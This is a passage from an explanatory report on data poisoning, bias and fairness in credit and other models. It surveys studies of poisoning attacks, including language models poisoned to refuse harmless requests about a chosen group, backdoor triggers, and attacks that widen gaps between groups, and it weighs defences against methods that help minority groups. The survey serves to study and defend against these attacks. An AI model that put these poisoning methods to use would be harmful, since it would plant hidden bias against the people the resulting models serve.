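Here *a* is the share of questions answered correctly with "unknown", and *r* is the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in 80 of the other 100, its score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6. A score of zero can mean that the model never guesses or that its guesses follow the stereotype as often as they go against it, so testers report accuracy as well. They also need the unambiguous questions to detect a model that answers "unknown" to everything.

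Anthropic's bias evaluations include BBQ and a test of political even-handedness. But a good score does not show how a model would judge loan applications, and earlier research has found that the wording of the prompt can change the results.

Testers can examine decisions more directly by changing one detail of a case and comparing the answers. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models real US mortgage applications, each in two versions. Both versions listed the same finances for the applicant, but one kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and the other replaced it with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The researchers built 8,373 such pairs and tried four prompts.

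Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often than the white-neighbourhood version in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications, against 34.0 per cent when the neighbourhood was white. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate. But when it refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood one, which could leave the applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

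This method does not require knowing who would have repaid, so wrong labels cannot distort the comparison. The results are strong evidence that these models respond to the neighbourhood. The gap may be a different size in actual lending, because lenders had already refused every application in the study and the prompt explicitly stated the neighbourhood's minority share. The paired neighbourhoods could also differ slightly in income, which may explain a small part of the gap.

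### Group data and the AI Act

To calculate any of the four fairness measures, the lender must know which applicants belong to group B. Many organisations avoid recording ethnicity or religion, and European data protection law restricts the use of such "special categories" of personal data, which also include health and sexual orientation. A lender without this data can't discover a gap between groups, even if it wants to correct one.

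Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop them, use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which keeps the permission and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. These additional groups may use the data only to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

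In every case the processing must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
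4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The article permits this processing but does not require it, and it states that the newly included organisations have no obligation under it to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias. Davenport (2025), who convenes a working group on the European standards for the Act, described the older provision in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* as "a conditional permission, not a requirement". He gave this as one reason for leaving the provision out of the standards, along with the difficulty of standardising phrases such as "strictly necessary". The amendment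 keeps that phrase, so a lender must still judge for itself when it applies.

Two of the conditions could make an assessment harder. Read literally, the fourth stops an outside assessor from seeing the group data, so the lender might have to run the calculations itself and hand over only the totals. The fifth requires the lender to delete the data once it has corrected a gap, although it would need that data to check a year later whether the gap has returned.

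## Telling an error, a bias and an attack apart

Suppose 50 people from group B repaid their loans, but the lender's file lists them as defaulters and labels them "not creditworthy". (This example leaves the 100 planted records aside.) The wrong entries could have got there in at least three ways:

1. A careless clerk misread a box on the form that these applicants had used.
2. A prejudiced clerk assumed that people from group B do not repay, and never checked.
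3. An attacker with the clerk's password changed the entries so that the model would refuse more people from group B.

Only the attacker was trying to change what a model learns, so only the attacker's changes are data poisoning. Errors, biases and attacks usually also differ in the pattern they leave in the data and in their effect on the model:

| | Intent | Usual pattern in the data | Usual effect on the model |
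|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Nobody wanted the entry to be wrong | Scattered through the file | Slightly less accurate for everyone |
| Bias | Someone disfavours a group, perhaps without noticing, or a method of collecting data happens to leave people out | Concentrated in one group | Worse for that group |
| Attack | Someone wants to change what a model learns | Wherever it suits the attacker | Whatever the attacker wanted, if the attack works |

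In the loan example, however, an error, a bias and an attack would all leave the same pattern in the data and produce the same model. Of group B's 1,000 records, 600 should read "creditworthy", but only 550 do.

The lender still needs to know what happened. It would correct the 50 entries in any case, and after a careless mistake it might only have to redesign the form. But a prejudiced clerk may have treated other applicants unlawfully, and an attacker may have changed other records or planted a backdoor.

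### The identical-data argument

The lender might hope that a clever enough statistical test could identify the cause. A short argument shows that no test can do so in every case:

1. The three histories can leave identical files, down to the last entry.
2. A statistical test calculates its answer from the file alone.
3. Given identical files, the test therefore returns the same answer. If the answer is "attack", it is wrong about both clerks. If the answer is "error", it misses the attacker.
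4. So no such test can always tell the histories apart, and anyone who has to know needs evidence of where the entries came from.

The first premise requires only that identical files are possible, not that they are common. The second may seem too strict, since many files also record who made each entry and when. But such a column is itself evidence of origin, and it is only as good as the protection against forging it. (A test that uses random numbers does not escape the argument, because it returns each answer with the same probability for identical files.)

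Tests can still rule out particular explanations. If a clerk had made 50 mistakes at random in a file where about one record in ten belongs to group B, the chance that all 50 would fall in group B would be about 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. The lender can therefore rule out random slips, but a misread form used mainly by group B, prejudice and an attack all remain possible.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves a version of this argument for automatic controllers that learn from a machine's sensor records. Suppose one sensor's record reads 10 and another's 4. The first sensor may really have measured 10. Or it may have measured 14 on a differently built machine, and an attacker subtracted the second sensor's reading from each entry. The stored data are identical, so every detector must give the same answer in both cases, even if we know that the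 attacker altered only a few sensors' records.

The proof assumes an attacker who knows everything about the machine, which the researchers call unrealistic but useful for studying the worst case. Their solution protects some of the records. The controller starts with only those, then uses fresh measurements to reconstruct the records that an attacker could have changed. This works only if the protected records contain enough information about the machine and nobody tampers with the fresh measurements.

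In the loan example, the lender can use bank statements to show that the 50 entries are wrong, then look up who made them. If the attacker used the clerk's password, the clerk's name appears in the log whether the cause was carelessness, prejudice or an attack, although a login from an unfamiliar computer would suggest an attack. To distinguish carelessness from prejudice, the lender could check how the clerk handled group A applicants who had used the same form. Even a complete log may not be enough to identify the cause, because it records actions and not motives.

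### Whether attacks leave unusual patterns

One objection is that real attackers have to change something, and the change should be detectable. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that any effective attack of the trigger-planting kind it covers leaves a statistically detectable trace. The paper's test runs reasonably fast and does better than guessing even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In trials on two image collections, its error rates were close to those of the best existing method.

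This is consistent with the identical-data argument, because the proof concerns a data source that was clean at some point. The defender has to know that some of the data are clean, and that knowledge is evidence of origin. Comparing data with clean records also shows only that something changed. If the lender compared its file with an older, correct copy, the 50 entries would stand out equally whether a clerk or an attacker had made them.

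When a detector has no clean reference data, an attacker can often avoid the patterns it looks for. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks that change the link between two features while leaving the totals for each feature intact. An attacker on the lender's file could relabel 50 good applicants from group B as "not creditworthy" and 50 bad ones from group A as "creditworthy". The number of records, the size of each group and the number of applicants labeled creditworthy would all stay the same. To notice the change, a detector would need to know how group and label normally go together. A file with 20 columns has 190 pairs to check, and an attacker could instead target sets of three columns, of which there are 1,140.

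*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every defence against backdoors rests on an assumption that an attacker may be able to break. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model, but attackers who know this can prevent the clustering. Others assume that the trigger is small or faint. The researchers broke that assumption by pasting hats onto correctly labelled training pictures of cats. The model then tended to classify pictures containing hats as cats.

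They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in a model trained on the unaltered pictures. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor. A model that nobody attacked can therefore look as if it had been attacked, and the reverse can also happen.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose looking for the strongest feature, the one for which each additional example changes the model's predictions most. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first. This is a sensible way to find dangerous features, but it works without determining intent. The strongest feature in an untouched dataset is a natural one, so someone still has to find out how the feature got there.

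The objection is right about careless attackers, and many attackers may be careless, so a lender should run anomaly checks. But a clean result is only weak evidence that no skilled attacker has tampered with the data.

### Attacks that aim at bias

The attacker in the loan example wants the model to disfavour group B. In 2020 several teams showed that poisoning can bias a model against a group without much loss of overall accuracy.

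Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, wrote a program that adjusts each planted record step by step to widen the gap between two groups as much as possible. They tested it on artificial data and on the COMPAS records of 6,167 defendants. In terms of the loan example, the poisoned models refused more good applicants from the disadvantaged group and approved more bad ones from the other. Accuracy fell only modestly. An older attack designed to lower accuracy reduced fairness much less.

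An attacker without access to the model could use a substitute trained on similar data. But with more than about 20 per cent poison, this version of the attack became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy enough for a developer to notice. It also had less effect on decision trees and random forests, which are commonly used for tabular data.

Solans and colleagues point out that their method also indicates the most damage that honest labelling mistakes could do. Other researchers have used similar calculations to add "antidote" records that make a model fairer, so whether the technique counts as an attack depends on the user's aim.

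Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, tested a simpler method, called anchoring, on German credit records, COMPAS and a survey of drug use:

1. The attacker picks a genuine record, such as a creditworthy woman's.
2. The attacker adds a nearly identical record of another woman with the opposite label.
3. For men, the attacker does the reverse, and adds creditworthy near-copies of men with bad credit.
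4. If the defender's anomaly filter would reject a planted record, the attacker moves it to the nearest position that the filter accepts.

The model's dividing line between good and bad credit then shifts against women. A planted record looks just like a clerk's mistake. The method widened the gaps between groups, although a slower one that calculated the best positions for the planted records usually did more harm. The attacker needs a lot of poison. The experiments included amounts from a tenth of the clean data to an equal amount, whereas the 50 wrong entries are half a per cent of the lender's file.

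Attacks on smaller groups need fewer records. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) used census data on 48,843 people to train a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They picked small groups by education, race and gender, and added examples from each group to the training data with the label reversed. Accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent when there were twice as many planted records as members of the group. The groups had at most 100 members, so the attack took no more than 200 records. In related attacks on the same data, accuracy for everyone else fell by about 1.4 percentage points on average.

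Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning methods cannot resist such attacks. If a method's predictions for each group depend mainly on that group's own records, an attacker can add enough false records to outnumber the genuine ones, and this takes fewer records for smaller groups. The proof covers only defences that run without human help, and the researchers suggest that people could catch such attacks with a varied and carefully labelled set of test cases. In practice, some groups were much harder to attack than others, and *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) investigates why.

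More recent work applies the same aim to language models. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group. The poison consisted of such questions followed by polite refusals, and the attackers also included the same questions about other groups with helpful answers. They then built two applications on poisoned models, with poison making up 1 per cent of the data:

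| Application | Test | Targeted group | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot | 100 questions, identical except for the patient's ethnicity | 23% refused (South Asian patients) | Very few refused |
| CV screening | 100 suitable CVs, identical except for the university | 27% rejected (Stanford graduates) | 2% rejected |

The usual defences did badly. A scanner for tampered adapters failed to flag any of the ten tested, even after it was trained on similar attacks. Another defence discards the training examples that are hardest for the model to learn. Discarding half the data this way removed 48 per cent of the poison, about what random deletion would achieve. The researchers suspect that refusals are easy to learn because safety training has already taught the model to refuse. For the same reason, a developer who carelessly collected too many cautious answers about one group might produce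 a similar model with no attacker involved.

Standard tests can miss planted bias in language models. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes adding a few examples in African American Vernacular English to the training data of two small models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The models then produced more racial stereotypes, especially when the prompt was in that dialect, but an automatic toxicity detector still gave their output low scores because it contained no openly abusive words. The effect was stronger in the larger model.

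The bias may concern a product or a person instead of a group. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests attacks that make a model mention a chosen name in a slanted way in one kind of task, using models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. On other tasks the name came up in only 0.47 per cent of answers on average, so a general test would probably find nothing. Larger models were not consistently safer. The direction of the bias may matter more than size. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an attack could make a chat model more negative about a topic, but hardly more positive than it already was.

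All these teams attacked their own models, so their results are not evidence that an attacker caused a gap that an assessor finds between groups.

### People who publish false material

Some people now openly try to spoil the data that AI companies collect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes an online movement that wants to feed future models enough bad information to make them less useful. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a group on the discussion site Reddit gained 46,000 followers between January and August. After a coordinated hoax, the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, told users for a time that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. (One of the posts blamed a bite from the vice-president, aged 205.)

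Whether this counts as poisoning depends partly on how the hoax reached the summary. AI search summaries usually draw on web pages the system looks up when someone asks a question, so the hoax may never have entered any training data. In that case, it was data poisoning under the draft European standard but not under the AI Act.

If such posts do enter training data, whether they count as poisoning depends on why people posted them. Someone who posts the hoax so that models will learn it is poisoning data, even if the attempt fails, while someone who reposts it because it is funny is only adding to the poor-quality data on the web, even if the wording is identical. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content was clearly satire. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, compared the group's methods with those of companies that publish material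 to make AI systems mention their brands. He said that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective.

A developer can delete a false post without knowing its author's motive. The motive matters afterwards, because a determined group might study the developer's filter and rewrite its posts to get past it, whereas jokers will not. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers of models for smaller languages may be more exposed, because an attacker can more easily fill a large share of the available text. They add that developers who publish their data sources and filters, as some open projects do, may help attackers.

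### The security agencies' guidance

The joint NSA guidance of May 2025 groups honest faults with attacks. Its chapter on "maliciously modified data" covers deliberate poisoning, but also statistical bias, missing metadata (information about where data came from and what they mean) and unintended duplicates. The agencies acknowledge there that some errors and duplicates are unintentional. Grouping them may be practical, since checking sources and cleaning data helps with all of them. But an assessor who finds duplicates in the lender's file and reports them under that heading would imply malice without evidence. Missing metadata also makes the cause of other problems harder to identify, because it removes evidence that could separate an attack from a mistake.

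The guidance also gives a rule for telling poisoning from data drift, a change over time in the data that a system receives. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attacker. The agencies reason that attackers often want a quick and significant effect.

A patient attacker can defeat this rule. Suppose the lender receives the outcomes of 20 group B loans each week, of which 12 are normally repaid. Each week, the attacker changes one repaid loan to a default. Chance alone often moves the weekly count by two or three, so nobody notices a drop of one. After 50 weeks, the attacker has changed 50 records and lowered group B's recorded repayment rate from 60 to 55 per cent, a drop the lender could easily blame on a mild recession.

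The rule can also misclassify a sudden honest change as an attack. If the lender starts recording monthly instead of yearly income, the typical figure falls overnight to a twelfth of its previous value. The NSA guidance itself lists similar changes as causes of drift, such as a switch from miles to kilometres or a merger that changes who uses which files. The rule would suggest that the 50 wrong entries were an attack if the careless clerk had made them all in one afternoon, and drift if the prejudiced clerk had made them over five years.

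Even if every attack were abrupt, most abrupt changes could still be non-malicious. Suppose a lender has ten abrupt, non-malicious changes a year, from software updates and new forms, and one attack every five years. Only one in 51 abrupt changes would be an attack. The agencies give no figures for how often either happens. Their rule is reasonable for deciding which change to investigate first, but investigators still have to look at who changed what.

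Some attacks, such as a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, produce no change for the rule to classify. For this reason, Esfandiari and colleagues note that tracking drift does not directly address poisoning.

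## When poisoning defences and help for minority groups work against each other

A lender that cannot tell an attack from an honest oddity may decide to delete anything unusual. Suppose its filter flags 500 of the 10,000 training records:

| | Records in the file | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Group A | 8,900 | 210 | 2.4% |

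The filter works well as a defence against poisoning, since only ten planted records remain. But it also removes a fifth of group B's records and hardly any of group A's, even though it does not use group membership.

Suppose the lender wants the model to work better for group B but has no record of who belongs to it. A common approach is to find the records a model gets wrong and count them many times in training, on the theory that many come from neglected groups. If this method picked the same 500 records and counted each 50 times, group B's share of the training data would rise from 10 to 31 per cent, and the planted records' share from 1 to 13 per cent.

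### Why both methods pick the same records

Training reduces the average error, so a model first learns the patterns that many records share. A record that breaks those patterns keeps a high loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the recorded answer. A common loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. This loss is 0.11 at *p* = 0.9 and 2.3 at *p* = 0.1.

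A planted record often has a high loss because the attacker wants the model to learn something that the other records contradict. A genuine record from a small group can have a high loss for a similar reason. Suppose a short credit history usually signals risk in group A, but many people in group B have a short history only because they moved to the country recently. A model trained mostly on group A predicts that these people will default. A record of one of them repaying looks like a mistake, and an attacker could have written the same record.

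If a record has a high loss or some related oddity, a poisoning defence deletes it, while a method for helping minorities gives it more weight. Both do this without any information about why the record is odd.

The same conflict arises outside security. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a privacy defence that removes records a model is likely to memorise. On a standard dataset of coloured digits, the defence removed minority records more often than majority ones, and accuracy fell more for minority groups. The paper calls this partly a matter of definition, because models tend to memorise rare data.

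### Extra weight for planted records

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured the conflict in both directions. They used two collections of pictures that are standard in research on minority groups:

- **Waterbirds** has 4,795 training pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, on land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Waterbirds on land are the smallest group, at 1.2 per cent of the poisoned training set.
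- **CelebA** has 162,770 training pictures of faces, which the model sorts into blond and not blond. Blond men are the smallest group, at 0.9 per cent.

The team tested two methods that help small groups and don't need group labels on the training pictures. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a deliberately restrained model, lists the training pictures it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which each of those pictures appears 100 times for Waterbirds or 50 times for CelebA. GEORGE trains a model, clusters the pictures by the model's internal representations of them, and then trains again with more weight on the clusters where the model does badly.

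The researchers then poisoned 1 or 2 per cent of the training data in three ways. In the backdoor attack, they added a small white square to some pictures and gave them the wrong label. Another attack used wrong labels to lower accuracy for one group, and the last slightly changed correctly labelled pictures so that the model would misclassify five chosen pictures. To isolate the effect of the extra weight, they also ran each method without giving extra weight to the poisoned pictures.

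| Method, data and attack | Planted pictures given extra weight | Smallest group given extra weight | Attack success, normal method | Attack success, planted pictures barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, one group | 98.2% | 94.6% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, chosen pictures | 100% | 96.2% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
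| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

(For the attack on one group, "success" means the relative drop in that group's accuracy.)

JTT gave extra weight to nearly all the planted pictures, and to a slightly larger share of them than of the smallest group. On CelebA, this turned a backdoor that almost never worked into one that almost always did. Barring the planted pictures barely changed worst-group accuracy there, meaning accuracy for the group on which the model does worst. It was 79.3 per cent with the normal method and 79.2 per cent with the planted pictures barred. Helping the minority therefore did not require amplifying the attack, but JTT had no way to avoid it.

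The result for chosen pictures is much weaker. With five targets, a success rate of 20 per cent means one picture, and the gap between 20.0 and 13.3 per cent comes from one picture in one of three runs.

Backdoors on CelebA worked in 91 to 98 per cent of cases when the researchers made the planted pictures from groups that were fairly easy for the model, but in only 0.1 per cent when they used blond men, the hardest group. An attacker did not need to know about the groups, because picking pictures at random from either class still gave success rates above 90 per cent.

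### Deletion of minority records

To test the reverse effect, the team used EPIc, a sanitisation method that removes suspicious records during training. EPIc repeatedly drops records whose gradients have few near neighbours. A record's gradient is the direction in which it would push the model's parameters. EPIc removed nearly all the planted pictures, but it also removed the smallest group at about the same rate, while the large groups lost far fewer.

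The researchers compared normal EPIc with a version that could not delete minority pictures. Under the CelebA backdoor attack, worst-group accuracy was 54.8 per cent with the restricted version and 40.5 per cent with the normal one. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 93.9 and 94.0 per cent respectively. The attack failed almost completely in both cases, so deleting the blond men had not noticeably improved security. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy and attack success would have missed the harm to the worst-off group.

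That comparison used a random tenth of CelebA, which would contain only about 150 blond men. The gap narrowed as the data grew:

| Share of CelebA used | Minority pictures protected | Normal EPIc | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 14.3 |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 2.3 |

With three runs per setting, the last gap is well within the noise. On Waterbirds the gaps ranged from 3.2 to 6.7 points. The fall from 55 to 41 per cent is therefore the largest the team measured between the two versions of EPIc, and it comes from a small sample. It may still be relevant to a lender with 1,000 records from group B, but not to a company with millions of examples from every group.

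### What the theorem proves

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also present what they call an impossibility result about an attacker who takes genuine records from the group that is easiest for the model and reverses their labels.

Suppose the easiest group to learn is creditworthy applicants from group A, and the model gives their correct label an average probability of 0.95. Each record's two probabilities add up to one, so after the attacker reverses the labels, the recorded labels get an average of 0.05. Creditworthy applicants from group B might average 0.40. The planted records are then harder to learn than the genuine minority records, and a method that gives extra weight to every record above some level of loss cannot give it to the minority without also giving it to the planted records.

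That argument compares averages, and individual records vary. Let *μ<sub>c</sub>* be the average for the genuine group, *μ<sub>p</sub>* the average for the planted records, and *σ* the standard deviation, which the theorem assumes is the same for both. It also assumes that the two vary independently and that the model is surer about its easiest genuine group than about any planted records. If

$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}-1}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}$$

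then a planted record has a higher loss than a genuine one with probability above 1 − *ε*. In the loan example, a guarantee of 90 per cent requires a standard deviation of at most 0.041, which is very little variation for a group of real people. At 0.11, the theorem guarantees only 51 per cent. (The true probability could be much higher, since the proof uses a bound that holds for any distribution.)

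"Impossibility" is also a strong word for this, because the theorem only rules out methods with a single cut-off. If planted records reliably had the highest losses, a defender could add an upper cut-off, discard the records above it and give extra weight only to those just below it. An upper cut-off would be hard to rely on, though, because an attacker can make the planted records from a group the model finds somewhat harder, so that their losses are similar to those of genuine minority records. On CelebA, planted pictures made from blond women, whom the model found harder than people who were not blond, still succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time.

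### Unusual participants in federated learning

In federated learning, the defence applies to whole participants instead of single records. In the earlier example, nine banks propose raising a parameter by 0.02 and a tenth proposes lowering it by 0.5. If the server takes the median of the proposals instead of the average, the parameter rises by 0.02 and the tenth bank has no effect. This is the right result if the tenth bank is an attacker, but if it is an honest bank with most of the customers from group B, the model loses most of what it could have learned about them.

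Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared three such defences with plain averaging. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest proposals for each parameter before averaging. SparseFed changes fewer than 5 per cent of the parameters in each round, which limits what one participant can teach the model.

| Defence | Fall in worst-group accuracy | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.7 points | None (rose by 0.2) |
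| Trimmed mean | 45.7 points | 10.6 points |
| SparseFed, data spread evenly | 42.7 points | 19.0 points |
| SparseFed, small groups held by a tenth of participants | 55.1 points | 12.3 points |

The SparseFed figures varied by more than 20 points between runs, so little can be concluded from their order. But every defence reduced performance for the worst-off group far more than it reduced average performance.

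Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested whether robust rules always reduce the smallest participant's influence, using real medical data from three collaborations of four or six hospitals or regions. In the heart disease data, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, did lose influence, with about half of an equal share under the median. In the skin image data, the largest centre, which held 53 per cent of the images, also had about half of an equal share, while the smallest centre gained influence. Another robust rule raised accuracy on that smallest centre's own patients from 76.6 to 91.3 per cent. Most of the rules discounted whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, and that was not always a small one.

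Less influence did not always mean lower accuracy either. The median raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital in the heart data from 66.6 to 69.8 per cent, but lowered it at the worst-served centre in the skin data from 43.8 to 37.1 per cent.

The conflict is sharpest when the developer deliberately favours participants for whom the model does badly. In one such scheme, each participant multiplies its update by its loss, so one with a loss of 3 sends an update three times as large. A defence that rejects large updates then rejects the participants the scheme was meant to help. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that such a filter rejected 22 to 36 per cent of honest updates from the fifth of participants with the highest loss, and caught only 61 to 69 per cent of malicious updates.

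Their own method, FUSE, separates an update's size from its content:

1. The server keeps 20 trusted examples of each class and works out how each class would push the model.
2. It tries to rebuild every update as a mixture of those pushes, with no negative amounts.
3. It rejects updates whose total amount is implausibly large compared with the others.
4. It then rejects the updates that fit no such mixture, up to a limit set in advance.

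FUSE rejected 0 to 10 per cent of the honest high-loss updates and 86 to 100 per cent of the malicious ones. It needs class labels but no group labels. Its theory assumes that participants differ only in how much of each class they have, which would fail if creditworthy applicants looked different at different banks. On news articles, FUSE rejected none of the malicious updates from one attack, but 68 per cent of the honest high-loss updates. When the researchers set its rejection limit for four attackers and there were none, it used the spare rejections on honest participants.

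Defences based on distance can also let malicious updates through. *Fairis* (2026) points out that an attacker who wants a biased model can keep its accuracy close to normal, so the malicious update does not stand out. The server might then reject the update from an honest but unusual bank and accept the attacker's.

### An attempt to combine the two kinds of method

One possible remedy is to have the defence check records before they receive extra weight. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds by running EPIc first, then removing every record it flagged from the list that JTT would amplify.

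Combining EPIc with JTT did not work. Stopping EPIc early left too many planted pictures in place, and the backdoor survived. Running it longer also removed the minority pictures, so JTT had little left to amplify. Getting attack success below 1 per cent reduced worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. When a perfect detector that flagged only the planted pictures replaced EPIc, attack success stayed below 1 per cent and worst-group accuracy was above 80 per cent. The two goals are therefore compatible in principle, but achieving both requires information that separates planted pictures from minority ones, and running two methods that rely on the same clue does not supply it.

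### Filtering within each group

Group membership is one source of such information. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposed Robust Fair Classification (RFC), which compares each record only with others of the same group and label. An applicant from group B who repaid despite a short credit history may look odd in the whole dataset but ordinary among creditworthy applicants from that group.

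1. RFC splits the data by group and label, which gives four parts in the loan example.
2. In each part, it finds the direction in which the records vary most and scores each record by how far along that direction it lies.
3. It proposes deleting the records at one extreme or the other, roughly the top tenth of the scores.
4. It retrains the model without each proposed set in turn and measures accuracy and the gap between groups on a clean validation set.
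5. It deletes the set whose removal helped most, then starts again.

A simple quota for each group would be less useful. If the lender deleted the oddest 5 per cent of each group, group B would never lose more than 5 per cent of its records. But if all 100 planted records were labelled as group B, the group would have 1,100 records and the lender would delete only 55, so at least 45 planted records would remain. RFC avoids this by deleting records wherever that improves the validation result.

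Xu and colleagues tested RFC on census data, where the model predicts income and the groups are men and women. They added planted records equal to 15 per cent of the clean data. The attack that damaged accuracy most reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 81.7 to 68.6 per cent. Under that attack, accuracy was 76.5 per cent with an earlier defence that looks for abnormal records across the whole file, and 80.0 per cent with RFC. Results on the COMPAS records were more mixed. Under the same attack, RFC's accuracy was slightly below that of the undefended model (65.3 against 66.5 per cent), although RFC reduced the largest group gap from about 20 to 15 points. These tests measured accuracy and group gaps, so they are only indirect evidence that RFC spares genuine minority records.

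The supporting theorem assumes that the clean records in each part follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If there are *K* genuine records for each planted one, the planted records score higher on average when their centre lies more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K+1)^2}{K-1}}$$

standard deviations from the centre of the genuine ones. If the attacker put all 100 planted records among 400 genuine refusals from group B, *K* would be 4 and the distance about 2.9. Among 5,900 approvals from group A, it would be about 7.9. Splitting the file therefore helps most when the attacker targets a small group, because the planted records then make up a large part of it.

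Like many fairness constraints, RFC needs the group label of every training record. It also needs a clean validation set with enough people from group B to show whether a deletion helped. With only 60 good applicants from that group, the margin of error on the gap was 12 points, so RFC could easily choose a deletion because of chance variation. Xu and colleagues tested only linear models, which add up weighted facts about a person, and left neural networks for later work.

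### Trusted reference sets

Another option is to compare the data with a small set of verified records, as several strong poisoning defences already do with 10 to 1,000 clean examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these defences to have the same problem if the reference set is a random sample. A hundred random Waterbirds pictures would include about one waterbird on land, and a hundred random loan records would include about ten people from group B. They suggest balancing the set by group but did not test this, and they warn that it is hard to collect enough minority examples and to be sure that none are planted.

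Two later methods use balanced or minority-heavy reference sets to weight each training record. They need group labels only for the reference records, so they need far fewer than RFC does.

In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how giving a record slightly more weight would change the model's errors on each group in the reference set. They raise the weights of records that would help the groups with the most errors, retrain the last layer of the model, and repeat. When they reversed up to 40 per cent of the labels in the data they were reweighting, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Correctly labelled minority pictures gained weight and nearly all the mislabelled ones ended up with a weight close to zero, whereas JTT could not distinguish between the two.

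Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, do not use the model's errors at all. Their method, POTER, calculates the cheapest way to turn the training data into the reference data, where moving weight between dissimilar records costs more. Each training record gets a number *f<sub>i</sub>* that shows how much extra weight on it would raise that cost, and its weight in training is

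$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where *τ* controls how sharply the weights differ. With *τ* = 1, a record with *f* = 0 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with *f* = 2. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" has a high loss, so JTT would probably amplify it. POTER compares it with verified waterbirds on land, finds little resemblance, and gives it a low weight.

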